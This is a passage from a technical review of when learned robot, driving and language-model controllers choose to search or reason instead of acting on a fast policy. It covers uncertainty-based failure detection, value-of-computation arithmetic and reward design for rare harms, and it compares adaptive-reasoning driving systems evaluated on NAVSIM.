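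Magnino and colleagues gave their controller a version of surprise, the gap between what the agent predicted and what happened. Surprise can reveal that a box is heavier than expected or that the floor is slippery but, like a loss of progress, it appears only after the robot has acted.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) detects erratic behavior from changes in the policy's action distribution over time. A robot that steadily repeats a useless movement would pass that check, so the paper also has a vision-language model judge the robot's progress on the task.

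### Learning from past searches

A designer can also run both the fast policy and the search in many practice states and record

g(s) = Q(s, a_search) − Q(s, a_fast),

where Q is the expected return from each action. A small network then learns to predict g(s) from information available before the search. This comes closest to the missing comparison, because g(s) is the benefit term in the value of computation. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, train a predictor of this kind for driving, using the measured change in plan quality from looking further ahead.

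Such a predictor can learn that the fast policy is wrong about ladders even if all its copies agree. It will miss kinds of error that never came up in practice and errors that the search also makes, particularly if the same faulty world model supplies the scores.

The predictor can err toward reacting. *TwiSTAR* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose controller chooses between quick retrieval, retrieval followed by ranking, and slow reasoning. The controller made the best choice in 78.3% of cases. In 13.4% it used quick retrieval when adding ranking would have been better, and in only 1.7% it reasoned slowly when a fast method would have been enough.

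Some designers train a predictor only on the fast policy's past successes and failures, without running search for comparison. This is easier, but the predictor then estimates whether the fast policy will fail, not whether search would do better, and search may fail in the same cases. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measured this difference by handing tasks from one robot policy to a stronger one. When they moved the camera, both policies got worse by similar amounts. When something partly hid the target object, the stronger policy succeeded 9 percentage points less often than the original.

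### Tests under changed conditions

Recent tests mostly use vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A common measure of a warning signal is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a failure predictor on the policy's internal activity and tests it on new tasks. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, add small random changes to one policy's weights and measure how much the resulting versions' actions differ. They test this on 6,000 simulated runs under 12 changed conditions. Keller and colleagues measure disagreement between two separately trained policies.

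| Test | Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, new tasks, two policies | Average entropy of the action tokens | 0.54 |
| | Trained failure predictor | 0.77 |
| Lee and Har, average of 12 changed conditions | Entropy of sampled movements | 0.843 |
| | Variance of sampled movements | 0.814 |
| | Disagreement between altered versions | 0.866 |
| Lee and Har, one test with moved objects | Entropy of sampled movements | 0.428 |
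| | Variance of sampled movements | 0.484 |
| | Disagreement between altered versions | 0.640 |
| Keller and colleagues, within a task, usual starting positions | Disagreement between two policies | 0.55 |
| Keller and colleagues, within a task, deliberately altered inputs | Disagreement between two policies | 0.75 |

The averages hide serious failures. In Lee and Har's test with moved objects, the policy succeeded only 21% of the time, yet both measures of hesitation scored below 0.5, meaning that the policy tended to hesitate less in the runs that failed. This would happen if the policy reached confidently for the place where an object used to be. Even when disagreement detected a failure, it did so on average 56% of the way through the run, which may be after the action that called for a search.

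Keller and colleagues also tested disagreement as a way to choose which situations to hand to the stronger policy. On a scale where 0 is random selection and 1 is perfect hindsight, disagreement scored 0.48, while the entropy of the policy's language tokens scored −0.06. But a count of the demonstrations the policy had trained on for each task scored 0.52, and disagreement was mostly picking out tasks with little training data. Its score fell to 0.07 when it was used to choose between starting positions within a task. Part of this drop reflects chance, since 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting position.

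In the test with altered inputs, such as a blacked-out camera or a reworded instruction, disagreement scored 0.40 within tasks. The test was favorable because the stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of alteration. Even so, an input's unfamiliarity was an imperfect predictor of whether it would reduce success. Mild image noise raised one warning score without reducing success, while changes to the scene cut success by about 40 percentage points but were detected only moderately well by the best detector.

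The designer also has to set a threshold for turning a score into a decision. Lee and Har set theirs by applying conformal prediction to successful runs in familiar conditions. This guarantees that a new successful run in the same conditions has at most a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm. The guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the threshold misses, and it no longer applies once conditions change.

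In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) show that a threshold can transfer badly. They tested the *SAFE* predictor on a physical robot facing new objects, clutter and different lighting. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.41, whereas flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73. Adding altered scenes and instructions to the training and calibration data raised F1 to 0.54, still below 0.73. With a second robot policy, the same change raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 from flagging every run.

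A threshold can also make a signal nearly useless without an obvious error. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026), disagreement for one type of learner usually stayed below the threshold set on expert data, so the signal hardly varied.

Designers can combine signals in different ways to trade missed failures against false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a detector that raises an alarm only if both the observation is unfamiliar and the action entropy is high, and it predicts 91% of failures. For robots whose failures could endanger people, the paper suggests raising an alarm on either signal, which catches more failures earlier but gives more false alarms. Neither rule catches a confident error in a situation that looks familiar.

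### What distillation does to the signal

Distillation can concentrate the remaining errors in states where the controller doesn't call the planner. In Labiosa and Hanna's joint training, the copies got new training data only from states where the controller had called the planner.

Suppose a robot meets 1,000 kinds of situation and its fast policy is wrong in 100 of them. In 80 of the 100, the copies of the policy disagree, so the controller searches and the copies learn the right action. In the other 20, the copies agree on the wrong action, so the controller doesn't search and they get no example to correct them. If nothing else changes, the error rate falls from 10% to 2% and disagreement falls almost to zero. Disagreement detected 80 of the original 100 errors, but it detects none of the 20 that remain.

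DAgger avoids this gap because the teacher gives the right action in every state the fast policy reaches, but here the teacher is the search, so it would have to run in all of those states during training. A predictor trained on past searches doesn't solve the problem by itself, because once searching stops it gets no new comparisons between the fast policy and the search, and the old ones were made with a fast policy that has since changed.

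Falling uncertainty does tend to reflect real competence. In the example, the fast policy makes only a fifth as many errors, and continuing to search everywhere would mostly waste time. Keller and colleagues found that policies succeeded more often on tasks where disagreement was low, with a rank correlation of 0.75. After ten rounds of additional training, disagreement still correlated with the number of demonstrations per task at 0.82. The correlation for the entropy of sampled movements had dropped from 0.64 to 0.21, so entropy became a much worse guide as the policy learned. In a bird-identification test, *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about −0.47 between disagreement and correctness, which is useful but leaves many errors undetected.

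Uncertainty can also rise again when it should. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) set an escalation threshold on one set of mathematics problems, then mixed in harder competition problems. Uncertainty rose, the system escalated more often, and its error rate stayed below the target. This is encouraging for visibly harder problems, but uncertainty may not rise at all when the policy treats a ladder as a box.

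When the copies mostly agree and the controller rarely searches, the fast policy may be competent or confidently wrong. To find out which, researchers would have to run the search in a random sample of the states where the controller chose to react. If the policy is competent, the search should rarely find a better action, even in new conditions. If it is confidently wrong, the search will keep finding large improvements in some states where the copies agree.

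*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines a suitable measure, average wrong agreement, which is how often two copies give the same wrong answer. With five copies and three inputs there are 30 comparisons, so 12 shared wrong answers give a score of 0.4. During distillation, disagreement would fall whether the copies were learning the right actions or the same wrong ones, but wrong agreement would approach zero only if they were learning the right ones. Researchers would need to judge whether an action is wrong partly by what happens in the world, because a fast policy and the search it copied can both be wrong about the ladder.

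## Will a controller trained on reward and cost search where mistakes are most dangerous?

Even a controller that could detect every mistake of the fast policy would have to decide which ones are worth the time to prevent. In the theory, an injury affects the value of a computation in the same way as a late parcel, through the reward and the probability the agent assigns to it. A small example can show when a trained controller will search in a dangerous state.

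### The same danger with three robots

A robot can nudge an obstacle aside (action A) or go round it (action B). A is worth 10 unless someone is standing on the obstacle, which has probability 0.01. In that case, A hurts them and is worth −90. B is always safe and worth 8. Searching subtracts 0.5 from the reward and always reveals whether someone is on the obstacle.

Suppose the reward includes the injury and the robot estimates the probability correctly. A averages 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−90) = 9.0, so without searching the robot takes A. If it searches, it takes A when nobody is there and B when somebody is, which averages 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 8 = 9.98. The gain of 0.98 exceeds the cost, so the robot searches.

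Now suppose the designers left the injury out of the reward. A is then worth 10 whether or not anyone gets hurt, so nothing the search could find would make the robot prefer B. The gain from searching is 0, so the robot reacts.

An overconfident robot's reward accounts for the injury, but the robot gives the injury a probability of only 0.0001. It calculates an expected reward of 9.99 for A, which searching would raise to 9.9998. The gain of 0.0098 is about a fiftieth of the cost of searching, so this robot reacts too.

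The two robots that react each hurt someone in about one encounter in 100, but only one of them can learn from these injuries. The overconfident robot loses 100 points each time it hurts someone, so enough encounters will correct its belief. The other robot receives 10 points every time, even when it hurts someone, so training will not change its behavior.

Even the well-informed robot accepts some danger. If *p* is the probability of the injury, searching gains 98*p* as long as the robot would otherwise take A, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 1 in 196. At 1 in 250, the robot nudges the obstacle without checking, which is the right choice under its reward. Designers who find that unacceptable have set the penalty too low. Valuing the injury at −9,992 would lower the threshold to 1 in 20,000. (Above 1 in 50 the robot in the original example takes B by default, and a search is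 useful because it might show that A is safe.)

### What has to hold before the agent searches

The example generalizes. An agent about to take a risky action should search if

p · d · (v_alt − v_harm) > c.

Here p is the probability the agent assigns to the danger, d is the chance that a search reveals a danger that is present, v_alt is the value of the best alternative, v_harm is the value the reward assigns to the harmful outcome, and c is the cost of searching. The agent will search in a dangerous state only if the reward accounts for the harm, the agent doesn't underestimate the probability of the danger, search can reveal the danger, a better action exists, and there is time to search. If any one of these conditions fails, the agent may react instead.

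The robot whose reward omits the injury gives it no weight, and the overconfident robot underestimates the probability of a mistake, for reasons such as errors shared among copies of the policy. Search can also fail to detect the danger because the world model is wrong. If the model predicts that ladders slide like boxes, then d is 0 and the search will approve the nudge. In the example, a search that finds the danger only half the time gains 0.49, just too little to justify searching. Sampling can also easily miss rare outcomes: a planner that simulates 32 futures has only a 28% chance of sampling an accident that happens in one future out of 100.

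Finding a danger gains little if every alternative is nearly as bad. If B were worth −60 instead of 8, the search would gain only 0.3. This often happens when a warning comes late. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, trained a network to predict imminent catastrophes and penalized an agent for approaching them. The warnings didn't seem to help when they covered only the last few steps, by which point the catastrophe was inevitable.

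The cost of searching may be a penalty that the designer sets for delay, which Magnino and colleagues call the economic value of computation. It may also be physical, because the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks, and safety margins shrink. They call this the physical value of computation.

A delay can also be as dangerous as the action it is meant to check. Suppose the agent is a car, and pausing to search carries a 1% chance of a collision worth −90. Even with no penalty for computation, searching would average 0.99 × 9.98 + 0.01 × (−90) = 8.98, slightly less than the 9.0 from acting at once.

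The analysis so far assumes an agent that can evaluate the formula. A trained controller has only its inputs to go on. If a dangerous state and a harmless one produce the same inputs, as they can in Box Push, the controller must treat them alike. The relevant *p* is then the average over all the states that produce those inputs, which may be far lower than the probability in the dangerous state.

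### Dangers that training may never include

Consider a danger that arises once in 100,000 episodes. Labiosa and Hanna's tests ran to 9,000 episodes in each environment. The probability that a test of this size never includes the danger is

(1 − 1/100,000)^9,000 ≈ 0.91.

Their experiment was not a safety test, and its 20 layouts were fixed, so the calculation only indicates what a test of that length could detect. Researchers would need about 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of meeting the once-in-100,000 danger at least once. At the 95% confidence level, 9,000 episodes without an accident are compatible with an accident rate as high as 1 in 3,000. A fleet of 1,000 robots making 100 deliveries a day each would meet the danger about once a day.

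Training runs are often longer than tests, but a controller can learn very little from a danger it meets once or twice. Such a danger also barely affects the average score. An injury scored at −1,000 that happens once in 100,000 episodes lowers the average return by 0.01. The margins of error on Labiosa and Hanna's average returns for their trained controllers range from 0.1 to 0.4, so a developer comparing scores with margins that wide could not tell a controller that prevents the injury from one that doesn't.

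The controller that prevents the injury might even score worse. If nothing distinguishes the dangerous episode from the others, the controller has to search in all 100,000 to prevent one accident. Each search subtracts 0.5 from the score, so this is worthwhile only if the penalty for the injury is about 50,000 or more. If the controller has an input that flags one episode in 100 as suspicious, and the dangerous episode is always among those, it needs only 1,000 searches, and a penalty of about 500 is enough. A rough warning signal can therefore do as much to make the controller search as a hundredfold increase in the penalty.

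An agent can forget a danger it met during training. Lipton and colleagues studied agents trained with DQN, which learns from a store of past experiences. Once an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, it stops generating examples of it. The old examples drop out of the store, or become a vanishing share of it if the agent keeps everything. The network then forgets what they taught it, and its behavior can drift back toward the catastrophe. A large penalty doesn't solve this, because the penalty is stored with those same examples. Even in simple test problems, the agents kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as they continued to learn. The researchers compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians occasionally to remember to avoid them. To prevent the forgetting, they kept examples of dangerous states in a separate, permanent store.

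A controller could forget in the same way. If it learns to search before nudging ladders, the accidents stop, and its recent experience includes the cost of every search but none of the injuries that searching prevented. Further training would then favor reacting until another accident happened.

### A critical state is not always worth a search

Since probabilities of harm are so hard to learn, a designer might prefer to search wherever the choice of action matters a great deal. Researchers have proposed several measures of this. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, define the importance of a state as

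I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a),

the gap between the best and the worst action, which they credit to an earlier thesis by J. A. Clouse. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* suggests a score from 0 to 1, proportional to the variance of the action values, and *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps the same scale. Both use criticality to speed up learning. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) also relies on variance, and gives the example of a narrow path between cliffs.

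These measures can differ sharply from the value of computation. The table shows the gap for each of the three robots, calculated from the action values the robot estimates before it searches.

| Robot | Value of A | Value of B | Gap | Gain from searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury in the reward, probability right | 9.0 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Injury left out of the reward | 10 | 8 | 2.0 | 0 |
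| Injury in the reward, probability underrated | 9.99 | 8 | 1.99 | 0.0098 |

The gap between the values of A and B is smallest for the only robot that should search. A's value is an average over the safe cases and the dangerous one, so taking the danger seriously brings it closer to B's and makes the choice look less important. The relevant gap is 8 − (−90) = 98, which the robot would find if a search revealed somebody on the obstacle. Multiplying this by the probability of 0.01 gives the gain of 0.98.

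A large gap can also occur where search is worthless. The open staircase on the delivery robot's route is an example if the fast policy never turns left there. Search can improve on the fast policy by at most the difference in value between the best action and the one the policy would have taken. Search is pointless when the true gap is zero, but when the gap is large, the agent still needs to know whether the fast policy is about to make a mistake.

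Torrey and Taylor tested almost this question in a different setting. A trained agent watched a student learn to play Pac-Man and could tell it the right move up to 1,000 times, about half the number of moves in one good game. Like search, the advice was limited and had no effect if the student was going to make the right move anyway. Saving the advice for important states was slightly but consistently better than giving it all at the start. Saving it for important states where the student had announced a wrong move was consistently better still.

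When the student didn't announce its moves, the teacher had to predict them. When its predictions were right about 80% of the time, the teacher still did better than one that considered importance alone. In a pairing where accuracy fell to 61%, it did slightly worse. Combining importance with the likelihood of a mistake is therefore right in principle, but it can do worse than using importance alone if the agent predicts mistakes badly.

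Grushin and colleagues encountered a related problem with true criticality, their measure of the loss from random actions. It measures how much worse than the fast policy an agent could do, whereas search is useful if the agent could do better. True criticality is low just before the agent destroys itself through its own mistake, because random actions would hardly make things worse.

The practical estimate of criticality is the gap between the best and worst actions, measured by value or by log probability. This estimate usually stays high before a fatal mistake, because the agent has learned from similar situations in which it acted well. But its relationship with true criticality is noisy and weak, and in *Pong* it underrated a whole range of important situations. In *Beamrider*, the highest 5% of readings caught 47% of one agent's losses but only 22% for an agent trained with a different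 algorithm. Both figures are well above the 5% expected by chance, but a controller that searched only at those moments would still have missed 53% of the first agent's losses and 78% of the second's.

The policy's entropy is even harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues' second definition calls a state critical if entropy is low, because the policy then puts most of its probability on a few actions, whereas a controller that uses entropy as a sign of uncertainty searches where it is high. Which rule makes sense depends on how the policy was trained. Huang and colleagues trained theirs to act as randomly as possible wherever this did little damage, so high entropy meant that the choice hardly mattered. In a policy trained to copy a search, high entropy may instead reflect uncertainty about which action is best. Even with their own policies, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable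 than entropy.

They also tested whether critical states help people decide when to take over from a self-driving car. Sixty participants saw two simulated driving policies, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants who had seen how each policy acted in its ten most critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy, but those who had watched a minute of driving or a selection of random states did not. The participants could judge whether the policy's action was right, which a criticality score does not measure.

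### Do language models reason more when more is at stake?

A language model can often infer from the task description what is at stake. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined whether models use that information, using 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. They rated the consequences of a wrong fix as low (a documentation error, for example), medium, or high (corrupted data or a security hole). Across five reasoning models, the amount of reasoning either had little relationship with the consequences or reached the token limit.

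Difficulty isn't a good proxy for consequences, because the correlation between them was close to zero, ranging from −0.11 to +0.05 depending on the rater. Difficulty was also a poor guide to where extra computation would help, with a correlation of −0.78 between difficulty and the benefit of a more expensive system. The hardest problems often stayed unsolved however much computation a system used.

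He and colleagues derive a priority rule that has the same form as the condition for searching. When upgrading any task costs the same, extra computation should go to the tasks with the largest

w · Δ,

where w is the weight of a failure's consequences and Δ is how much the computation raises the chance of success. They couldn't predict Δ in advance, but they could predict w. From the problem description alone, a small language model recognized 39 of the 44 high-consequence tasks and rated none of the other five as low. Giving the expensive systems to the most consequential tasks raised the success rate on high-consequence tasks to 51.1%, from 19.4% under random assignment, with no change in overall accuracy. The information was there before any work on the fix began, and the models' own allocation of reasoning made little use of it.

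Tests that state how much each task is worth give similar results. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), a model takes an exam with a single reasoning budget and can see how many points each question is worth. The paper concludes that reasoning models fail to ration their computation across the questions. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) describes their response to point values as weak. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave six models sets of six problems with a shared budget, and found that they used it in the order the problems appeared rather than according to what each was worth. Based on what the models could solve one problem at a time, a better division of the same budget would have produced an average of 1.16 more correct answers per set.

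Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked language models to act as managers and assign projects either to an AI system or to a human worker who might enjoy them. Of the ten models whose reasoning tokens they could count, nine used fewer when a project was labeled high-stakes than when it was labeled low-stakes. This result looks worse than it is.

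Value of computation may explain this. Every model gave more weight to accuracy as the stakes rose, and at high stakes some always chose the more accurate worker when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted. The high-stakes label had made the choice easy, so further reasoning was less likely to change it. All ten models reasoned more when the two criteria conflicted. The analysis was exploratory and did not involve physical danger, but it shows how high stakes can lower the value of thinking if they settle the question. Thinking less is harmless in such cases when the obvious choice is also the safe one.

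### The case for ordinary optimization

A defender of ordinary optimization can accept all of this and still argue that danger needs no special rule. The benefit of searching scales with the size of the harm it might prevent, so if a harm is ten times as bad, the agent will search when its probability is roughly a tenth as high. This happens automatically as long as the agent's reward penalizes the harm and the agent recognizes the risk. A separate rule such as "always search near people" would depend on the same imperfect perception, waste time where the fast policy is already right, and create new danger where stopping is unsafe.

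Some evidence suggests it will. The controller in Magnino and colleagues' wheeled robot learned to avoid collisions from a penalty alone, without a rule about when to think. But about a quarter of runs failed even with the best fixed setting, so the controller had many accidents to learn from.

In principle, optimization can even account for dangers that have never occurred. Suppose an agent starts by treating every probability of injury as equally plausible, then sees 9,000 episodes without an injury. By Laplace's rule of succession, it should now estimate the chance of injury as 1 in 9,002, not zero. With the injury valued at −10,000 and everything else as in the example, searching gains about 1.1, twice its cost, so the agent should search.

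Reinforcement learning normally adjusts the controller according to the rewards the agent received in training, rather than by making this calculation. If no injury occurred in training, the penalty for injury never affected those rewards, so the controller learns the same thing whether the designers set the penalty at zero, 90 or 10 million. Ordinary optimization can therefore be enough for harms that are penalized and common in training. For rare harms, designers have to stage the danger in training or give the agent an estimate of its probability from another source.

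## Where do adaptive driving systems choose to deliberate?

Driving is a natural place to look for controllers that reason where mistakes are dangerous, because the usual training reward already penalizes collisions. Since 2025, several research groups have built vision-language-action models that can either output a path for the car immediately or write out their reasoning first. The direct answer is the fast policy, and the same network is usually also the controller, since its first output commits it to one mode. The reasoning tends to follow a fixed template (road boundaries, traffic lights, nearby vehicles, then a decision), so it describes the scene more than it compares possible actions.

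### What the NAVSIM score rewards

Most of these systems train and compete on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic. The model sees one moment of a recording and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then carries out the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model can't revise its plan along the way and that the other road users don't react to it.

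The NAVSIM driving score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC, the no-collision score, is 1 if the car causes no collision and 0.5 or 0 if it does, depending on severity. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it doesn't. EP measures progress along the route, TTC measures whether the car comes too close in time to a collision, and C measures comfort. Researchers multiply the results by 100, and the recorded human drivers score 94.8.

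A severe collision reduces the score to 0 because NC multiplies everything else. The score can't go below 0, so a crash loses only the points the drive would otherwise have scored. Suppose a brisk plan has EP = 0.8 and full marks for the rest, for a score of 11/12, or 0.92. A cautious plan with EP = 0.4 scores 9/12, or 0.75. The brisk plan has the higher expected score as long as its chance of a severe collision is below 18%. If a severe collision scored −10 instead of 0, the limit would be about 1.5%.

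Training on this score does make models drive faster and collide more. In *AdaThinkDrive*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained to copy human drivers, which had a no-collision score of 98.9 and a progress score of 80.6. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the driving score and correct formatting raised progress to 87.8 but lowered the no-collision score to 96.7. Adding a reward for finishing near the human driver's endpoint brought the no-collision score back up to 98.3. In *CAR-VLA*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern on the benchmark's second version. Progress rose from 86.3 to 93.5, and the no-collision score fell from 98.6 to 97.1 until they added a similar reward.

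The no-collision score is also hard to interpret as a measure of safety because it combines severe and milder collisions. An average of 98.4 could mean severe collisions in 1.6% of scenes, milder ones in 3.2%, or a mixture. On a test set of about 12,000 scenes, that is roughly 190 to 380 collisions.

### AdaThinkDrive and its scene labels

AdaThinkDrive, a driving model published in September 2025, reasons in some scenes and not in others. Luo and colleagues first compared models that always reasoned with models that never did, and found that reasoning made driving worse in simple scenes and better in complicated ones. They then trained a single model to answer either way, using two target answers for every scene, one with reasoning and one without.

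They had sorted the scenes into three levels, based on whether the car is near a road boundary and whether there is a critical object. A critical object is a vehicle or other road user that is in the car's lane, likely to merge into it, or about to cross the car's path. Scenes with neither a nearby boundary nor a critical object count as simple, and the rest count as challenging.

These labels enter the reward in the last stage of training, which works as follows.

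1. The model writes 12 answers for a scene, some with reasoning and some without.
2. The simulator scores every answer, and the training program averages the scores separately for the two modes.
3. If the scene has the label "simple", every direct answer earns a bonus of 1 and every reasoned answer earns none.
4. The bonus moves to the reasoned answers only if their average score is higher, that average is above 0.9, and they outnumber the direct answers.
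5. If the scene has the label "challenging", the same rules apply with the two modes exchanged.

The bonus is added to the driving score, the format reward and the endpoint reward. It is as large as the highest possible driving score, so it can outweigh driving quality. Suppose a scene is labeled "simple", but direct answers always crash and score 0, while reasoned answers always score 0.85. Because 0.85 is below the 0.9 threshold, the bonus stays with the direct answers. If the format and endpoint rewards are equal, a crash then receives 1 and a good drive receives 0.85. This case is extreme, and the endpoint reward would often counteract it, but the label is hardest to override in scenes where the car drives poorly in both modes.

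The trained model reasoned in 96% of challenging scenes and answered directly in 84% of simple ones. It scored 90.3 on NAVSIM, compared with 88.9 for a model that always reasoned and 88.3 for one that never did. It took an average of 0.74 seconds per plan, compared with 0.86 for the model that always reasoned and 0.68 for the one that never did.

The 96% and 84% figures show that a model can learn to recognize the researchers' scene categories from a camera image and a few numbers about the vehicle's motion, which is useful if the categories are the right ones. They don't show that a controller trained on reward and cost finds the hard scenes by itself, because the researchers' labels decided which mode got the bonus by default, and the same labels define the categories in the result. The reward also contains no penalty for time.

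These features are a doubtful guide to danger. A car ahead in the same lane counts as a critical object whether it is cruising steadily or braking hard. The collision results don't suggest that the challenging scenes, those with both features, were more dangerous either. AdaThinkDrive's no-collision score was 99.4 in those scenes and 98.8 in simple ones. Its drivable-area score was lower in the challenging scenes, at 94.6 against 98.1, so the added difficulty was mainly in staying on the road.

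Much of AdaThinkDrive's improvement probably doesn't come from choosing when to reason. In the most challenging scenes, where it nearly always reasons, it beat the model that always reasons by 2.0 points. In simple scenes, where it seldom reasons, it beat the model that never reasons by 2.2 points. Training on answers with and without reasoning may have improved both kinds.

### What the choice looks like without labels

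*STEER* (2026), published in November, describes a model that learns the choice from driving results without any scene labels. Its first token selects reasoning or a direct answer. During training, the model answers each scene 16 times, and when it is uncertain which mode to use, the training program forces some answers into each so that their results can be compared. The token that selected the mode then gets its own training signal,

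A = r − r̄_other,

where r is the reward of the answer and r̄_other is the average reward of the answers in the other mode. If reasoned answers average 0.9 and direct ones 0.8, a typical reasoned answer gets +0.1 and a typical direct answer gets −0.1, so the model becomes more likely to reason in scenes like that one.

This is close to the benefit term in the value of computation, with nothing subtracted for time. But the reward formula differs slightly between the two modes. A direct answer with driving score s earns 0.1 + 0.9s. A reasoned answer earns 0.1 + 0.8s, plus 0.1 if the path matches the reasoning. When both modes crash, the reasoned answer can earn 0.2 and the direct one only 0.1, which gives the model a small incentive to reason in scenes it handles badly.

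By the end of training, 64% of the model's answers included reasoning. The researchers then tested the same trained model in three ways.

| Mode | No-collision score | Time-to-collision score | Progress | NAVSIM score | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 97.6 | 92.1 | 89.0 | 89.9 | 2.4 |
| Always reason | 97.5 | 91.9 | 90.3 | 90.8 | 6.7 |
| Model chooses | 97.4 | 92.3 | 90.2 | 91.2 | 5.1 |

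Choosing when to reason gave the best overall score and took less time than always reasoning. Reasoning improved progress and helped the car stay on the road, but neither reasoning nor choosing made a visible difference to collisions. The differences in time-to-collision score in the table are smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations, which was about 1.1 points. If reasoning seldom prevents a collision, a controller trained on these results can learn little about where it would. In that case, this model may also not meet one of the conditions for escalation, that search can reveal the danger.

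*STEER* also tests how well the model chooses between modes by running it in both on every test scene and comparing the scores. The model had picked the better mode 81.1% of the time, and its choices scored an average of 0.018 below the better mode on a scale from 0 to 1. That average could come from losing a little progress in many scenes, or from choosing well almost everywhere but crashing in one scene out of 50 where the other mode would have scored 0.9. The paper lists rare, serious errors of this kind among the topics for further study.

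### Predicting how much reasoning will help

Rong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-Drive*, measured the benefit of reasoning directly. They took 1,497 driving scenes and had the same model plan each one twice, with and without reasoning. The benefit of reasoning in scene i is

Δᵢ = Lᵢ(fast) − Lᵢ(slow),

where L is the average distance, over five seconds, between the planned path and the one the human driver took.

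Reasoning brought the plan closer to the recorded path in 53.5% of scenes and moved it further away in 46.5%. Coarse features of the scene, such as speed, did not reliably predict which would happen. Across three frames from the same short clip, the benefit was no more consistent than chance. Some of this variation may be random, since a language model can produce a somewhat different plan each time and each scene had only one plan per mode.

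SAGE-Drive therefore computes the fast plan first, then predicts Δ from the shape of that plan and features of the scene, and reasons only where the predicted benefit is highest. The results below come from 225 test scenes in drives it had not trained on.

| Scenes with reasoning | How SAGE-Drive or the baseline chooses them | Average distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.5279 m |
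| 20% | At random | 1.5252 m |
| 20% | Highest predicted benefit | 1.5191 m |
| 35% | Highest predicted benefit | 1.5148 m |
| All | – | 1.5141 m |

SAGE-Drive reasoned in a fifth of the scenes and kept about 64% of the gain from reasoning in all of them. But reasoning in every scene brought the average plan only 1.4 centimeters closer to the recorded path, on an error of about 1.5 meters, and SAGE-Drive brought it 0.9 centimeters closer. SAGE-Drive selected only 45 scenes, so a few lucky choices could have affected the result considerably.

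The more important limit is that the training target is based on distance from the recorded path, which doesn't measure danger. Suppose the human driver passed a cyclist with half a meter to spare. A plan that runs half a meter closer hits the cyclist but has an average error of only 0.5 meters. A plan that slows down and stays behind the cyclist may end up many meters short of the human driver's position. If reasoning replaces the first plan with the second, that reasoning is labeled harmful in SAGE-Drive's training data. The results therefore don't show whether the selected scenes were dangerous.

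The method also ranks a whole batch of scenes and takes the top fifth, but a car meets scenes one at a time and would need a threshold instead. Reasoning was slow. In a test with deadlines, the share of scenes in which the model could finish reasoning rose sharply only as the deadline approached 22 seconds, more than four times as long as the period the plan covers. Rong and colleagues leave for future work both real-time selection and tests in which traffic reacts to the car.

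### Separating complexity from risk

Unlike these three systems, CAR-VLA, published in September 2026, directly assesses whether something bad is about to happen. Chen and colleagues distinguish a scene's *complexity*, which comes from road layout, traffic rules, tight spaces and poor visibility, from its *dynamic risk*, which depends on how other road users are moving, whether their paths conflict with the car's, and how much time remains to respond. A junction full of closure signs is complex even if nobody is near it, whereas a car that suddenly cuts in on a straight, otherwise empty road creates a high risk in a simple scene.

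The two are easy to confuse. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers on reasoning in driving, cites AdaThinkDrive as an example of reasoning only in uncertain or high-risk scenes. But AdaThinkDrive's labels would class the busy junction and the sudden cut-in in much the same way.

CAR-VLA's model first outputs one of four scene categories, which determines how it reasons. In complex, low-risk scenes, it reasons at length. In any high-risk scene, it writes five short items: the main hazard, its urgency, the feasible maneuvers, the limits on them, and the action to take. The table adds the distance a car travels at 50 km/h in the time each mode takes.

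| Scene | Reasoning tokens | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, low risk | 0 | 1.469 s | 20 m |
| High risk, simple or complex | 127 | 1.986 s | 28 m |
| Complex, low risk | 505 | 3.465 s | 48 m |

The short mode is a sensible compromise between the benefit of thinking and the danger of delay. The vehicle travels about 20 meters less before the system answers than it would in the long mode, but still 7 meters more than if the system answered directly. The hazard report therefore has to improve the plan enough to justify the extra 7 meters.

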